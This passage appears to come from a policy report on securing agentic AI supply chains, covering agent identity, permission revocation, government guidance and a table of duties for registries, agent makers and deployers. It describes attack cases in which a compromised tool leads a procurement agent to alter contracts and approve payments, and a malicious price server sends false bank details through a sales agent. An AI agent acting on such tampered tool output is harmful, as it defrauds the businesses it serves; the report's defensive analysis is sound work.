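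Even a single company can struggle to trace the cause of an agent's harmful action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity. To help trace the cause, the logs would also need to record which tool's output led to each action.

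Revoking an agent's access may not stop it at once either. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buying agent that checks its spending limit only when a negotiation begins. Its owner lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the talks, but the agent still closes a deal above the new limit. To prevent this, the software has to recheck permissions before every important action. It also has to stop any other agents that the first one has started.

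In a marketplace, the shop can see the quote but not the tools behind it. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the company to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that version is true. The log might still not cover the tools behind the sales agent, so the marketplace's contract should also require the supplier to name the component and version involved. A waiting period before payments clear would give people time to stop a transfer, but it would slow trade.

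The shop can block the sales agent, but without a common authority it can't make the supplier investigate. It could sue the supplier if it knew the supplier's legal name and address, but a lawsuit would take months, and the server would go on sending false bank details to other buyers in the meantime. Reid and colleagues find that nobody has brought the operators of registries, marketplaces and identity services together to agree on an emergency stop. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its stop interrupted other companies' business.

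At every tier, the server's registry or author is responsible for withdrawing it for the wider public. A company that controls both agents can protect itself quickly, but it can't remove the server from anyone else's machine.

### Agent identity and signed descriptions

Other companies have to recognise an agent before they can cut it off. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, linked to a named owner. Payment companies have begun to identify agents in this way. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer see that an agent made a purchase.

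Agents with no previous contact also need a way to identify themselves to each other. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, an agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its name, provider, web address, abilities and sign-in requirements. The provider can sign the card but doesn't have to. If the card is signed, a buyer can check the signature to confirm that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has changed it since. The buyer still needs a trustworthy source to confirm that the key belongs to the provider.

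The sales agent's card would remain valid after the attack because it doesn't list the price server. The supplier could add a hash of its bill of materials to the card and update the hash whenever a component changed. The shop would then notice the change but wouldn't know whether it was harmful. Publishing the full bill of materials would give the shop more information, but it would also help attackers.

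Reid and colleagues describe a technique that might help. It lets an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its balance. An independent checker could similarly certify that none of the supplier's components is on a current list of malicious versions. This check would catch the price server only after somebody had reported it.

Technical standards for identifying agents in open environments already exist. A decentralised identifier is one that an agent's owner can create without a central registry, and a verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder. Reid and colleagues conclude that a widely trusted issuer is still missing. They compare such an issuer to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates for secure websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and a fraudster can pass that check. A similar service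 for agents would make impersonation harder without showing that an agent's owner is honest.

Revoking a credential is difficult too, because no central service keeps a list of everyone who might rely on it. Current decentralised systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly. Reid and colleagues think this works poorly for long-running agents. Automatic renewal would help, though an agent might have to stop working whenever the issuer was offline.

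Reputation scores are also unreliable when identities are easy to create. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for agents, found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 per person. If a marketplace counted each agent as a separate customer, one dishonest supplier could write itself dozens of good reviews. Limiting each person to one main credential would prevent this, but people would have to prove who they are, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are hard to do on a large scale.

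### Voluntary guidance from governments

In January 2026, Singapore's communications and media regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the first government framework specifically for agents. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even if they use somebody else's agents.

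The guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners followed on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The six agencies come from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their recommendations are also voluntary.

In August 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, proposed a set of control overlays, with separate ones for single agents and for several agents working together. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. In February 2026 NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to agents. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but it is generally voluntary for private companies.

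The Five Eyes agencies give the most direct advice on provenance. Their best practices cover managing third-party components, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian agency also told organisations in July to validate outside tools and dependencies before deployment. The supplier could have done this and still received the malicious update later.

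Reid and colleagues credit Singapore's framework with taint tracing, a method that continues after deployment. It labels each piece of data with its origin and keeps the label as the data moves between agents. This could show that the bank details came from the price server, provided the label stayed attached when the sales agent rewrote them. NIST's catalogue has controls for recording where components come from, though these predate agents.

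The three sets of guidance agree more closely on isolation. The first of the Singapore framework's four dimensions is assessing and limiting risks in advance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). NIST's catalogue covers separating running programs and limiting network connections. The Five Eyes agencies warn that poor separation lets an attacker move from one agent to another. They advise organisations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out a buying agent that pays by itself. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to have a person approve agents' actions, particularly when third-party services are involved. A person who compared the bank details with an earlier invoice might have stopped the false payment.

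Disclosure gets less attention. None of the other three dimensions of Singapore's framework (human accountability, technical controls and end-user responsibility) is specifically about reporting flaws. The Five Eyes agencies call for organisations to share threat intelligence, which can spread news of an attack but doesn't settle who must report a flawed component to whom. NIST's catalogue does include a public channel for vulnerability reports. Because all this guidance is voluntary for private companies, the shop can't use it to make the supplier name the server and would need a clause in its contract instead.

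### Duties by actor

In the table, "done today" means the actor already performs the duty, though not necessarily in every case. "Voluntary" means some actors perform it by choice, and "missing" means no general rule or service provides it.

| Actor | Duty | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component author | Sign releases and record their builds | Voluntary | npm offers build attestations, but many packages lack them |
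| Component author | Repair flawed dependencies | Voluntary | ClawHub authors acted on 1.7% of advisories in six months |
| Registry | Remove malicious components | Done today | PyPI removed the package by Mythos 5 after about an hour |
| Registry | Disable copies already installed | Missing | ClawHub's removals protect only new users |
| Protocol steward | Accept private reports of flaws | Done today | The MCP project accepts them for its specification and SDKs |
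| Protocol steward | Require isolation of local servers | Missing | MCP's guidance only recommends it |
| Agent maker | Confine components by default | Voluntary | Codex confines commands but not MCP servers |
| Agent maker | Check that pinned code is the code installed | Voluntary | Claude Code and Codex added the check; GitHub had reported no fix for Copilot by late September |
| Deploying organisation | Keep an inventory and logs | Voluntary | The Australian agency recommends logging; the shop has no legal duty to list its agents' components |
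| Deploying organisation | Warn companies with connected agents | Missing | Reid and colleagues found little sharing of incidents |
| CVE authority | Assign public identifiers to flaws | Done today | LiteLLM's flaw received one, but Plugin4Shell had none in mid-September |
| Government | Require reports of exploited flaws | Done today in the EU | Manufacturers have had to report them since September 2026 |
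| Government | Ensure that a trusted issuer of agent identities exists | Missing | Reid and colleagues found no such issuer |

All four missing duties would require an actor to do something beyond its own product or systems. A registry can delete its own copy of a server without help, but it needs every agent maker to cooperate in order to disable installed copies.

The author's duties also depend on somebody understanding the component. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The person who publishes such a server can answer a vulnerability report but may not know the code well enough to fix the flaw.

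### A few gatekeepers or many authors?

Large registries and agent makers can protect many users with a single change. ClawHub had 17,130 authors in March 2026. If each spent two hours a year on signatures, component lists and security reports, the total would be about 34,000 hours, roughly the working year of 20 people. Much of that work would be unpaid, and the registry could automate part of it for everyone. In the ClawHub study, a change to how the agent ran commands stopped most of the successful attacks, and no author had to repair a skill.

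If the duties grew, some volunteers would leave and others would publish elsewhere. More than 1.4 million skills are available through GitHub, so a registry's rules protect users only if users' agents refuse components from other sources. But an agent maker that enforced this would control what its customers could run.

The power to ban components is easy to misuse. Several agent makers also sell their own models and plugins, and could reject a competitor's component on security grounds that outsiders can't check. A mistaken ban could halt a small company's sales overnight. Reid and colleagues also cite a warning that identity systems can lock customers into one vendor. They add that, in open environments, agents with a good reputation attract more business, which raises their reputation further whether or not their work is better.

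Gatekeepers also lack some of the knowledge they need. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so approving each component separately is not enough. A sandbox around the price server would have protected the supplier's files, but the buyer would still have received the false bank details as ordinary data. The shop knows that a new account number is a reason to stop a payment, but the registry doesn't know that the shop makes payments.

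It makes sense to assign each duty to whoever has the information and means to carry it out. Registries could verify publishers, sign and scan releases, and send withdrawal notices. Agent makers could confine components and act on those notices. Companies that deploy agents would set the permissions, keep the logs and warn their trading partners. A volunteer who writes a component would need only to provide a working contact or state clearly that nobody maintains it, while an author who sells a component should also repair it.

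The gatekeepers would need limits too. They should give written reasons for a ban and allow an appeal to someone outside the company. Users should be able to run an unapproved component at their own risk in a strict sandbox. If signatures and identities worked across registries, an author could leave an unfair registry without losing their reputation. The companies that earn money from agents could pay for most of this, since their products depend on free components. Sponsors already fund Let's Encrypt, a free public service.

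Funding alone won't persuade companies to warn one another about attacks, because a supplier that reports one is embarrassed while most of the benefit goes to others. A marketplace can make reporting a condition of membership, but where there is no marketplace, probably only a government can require it.
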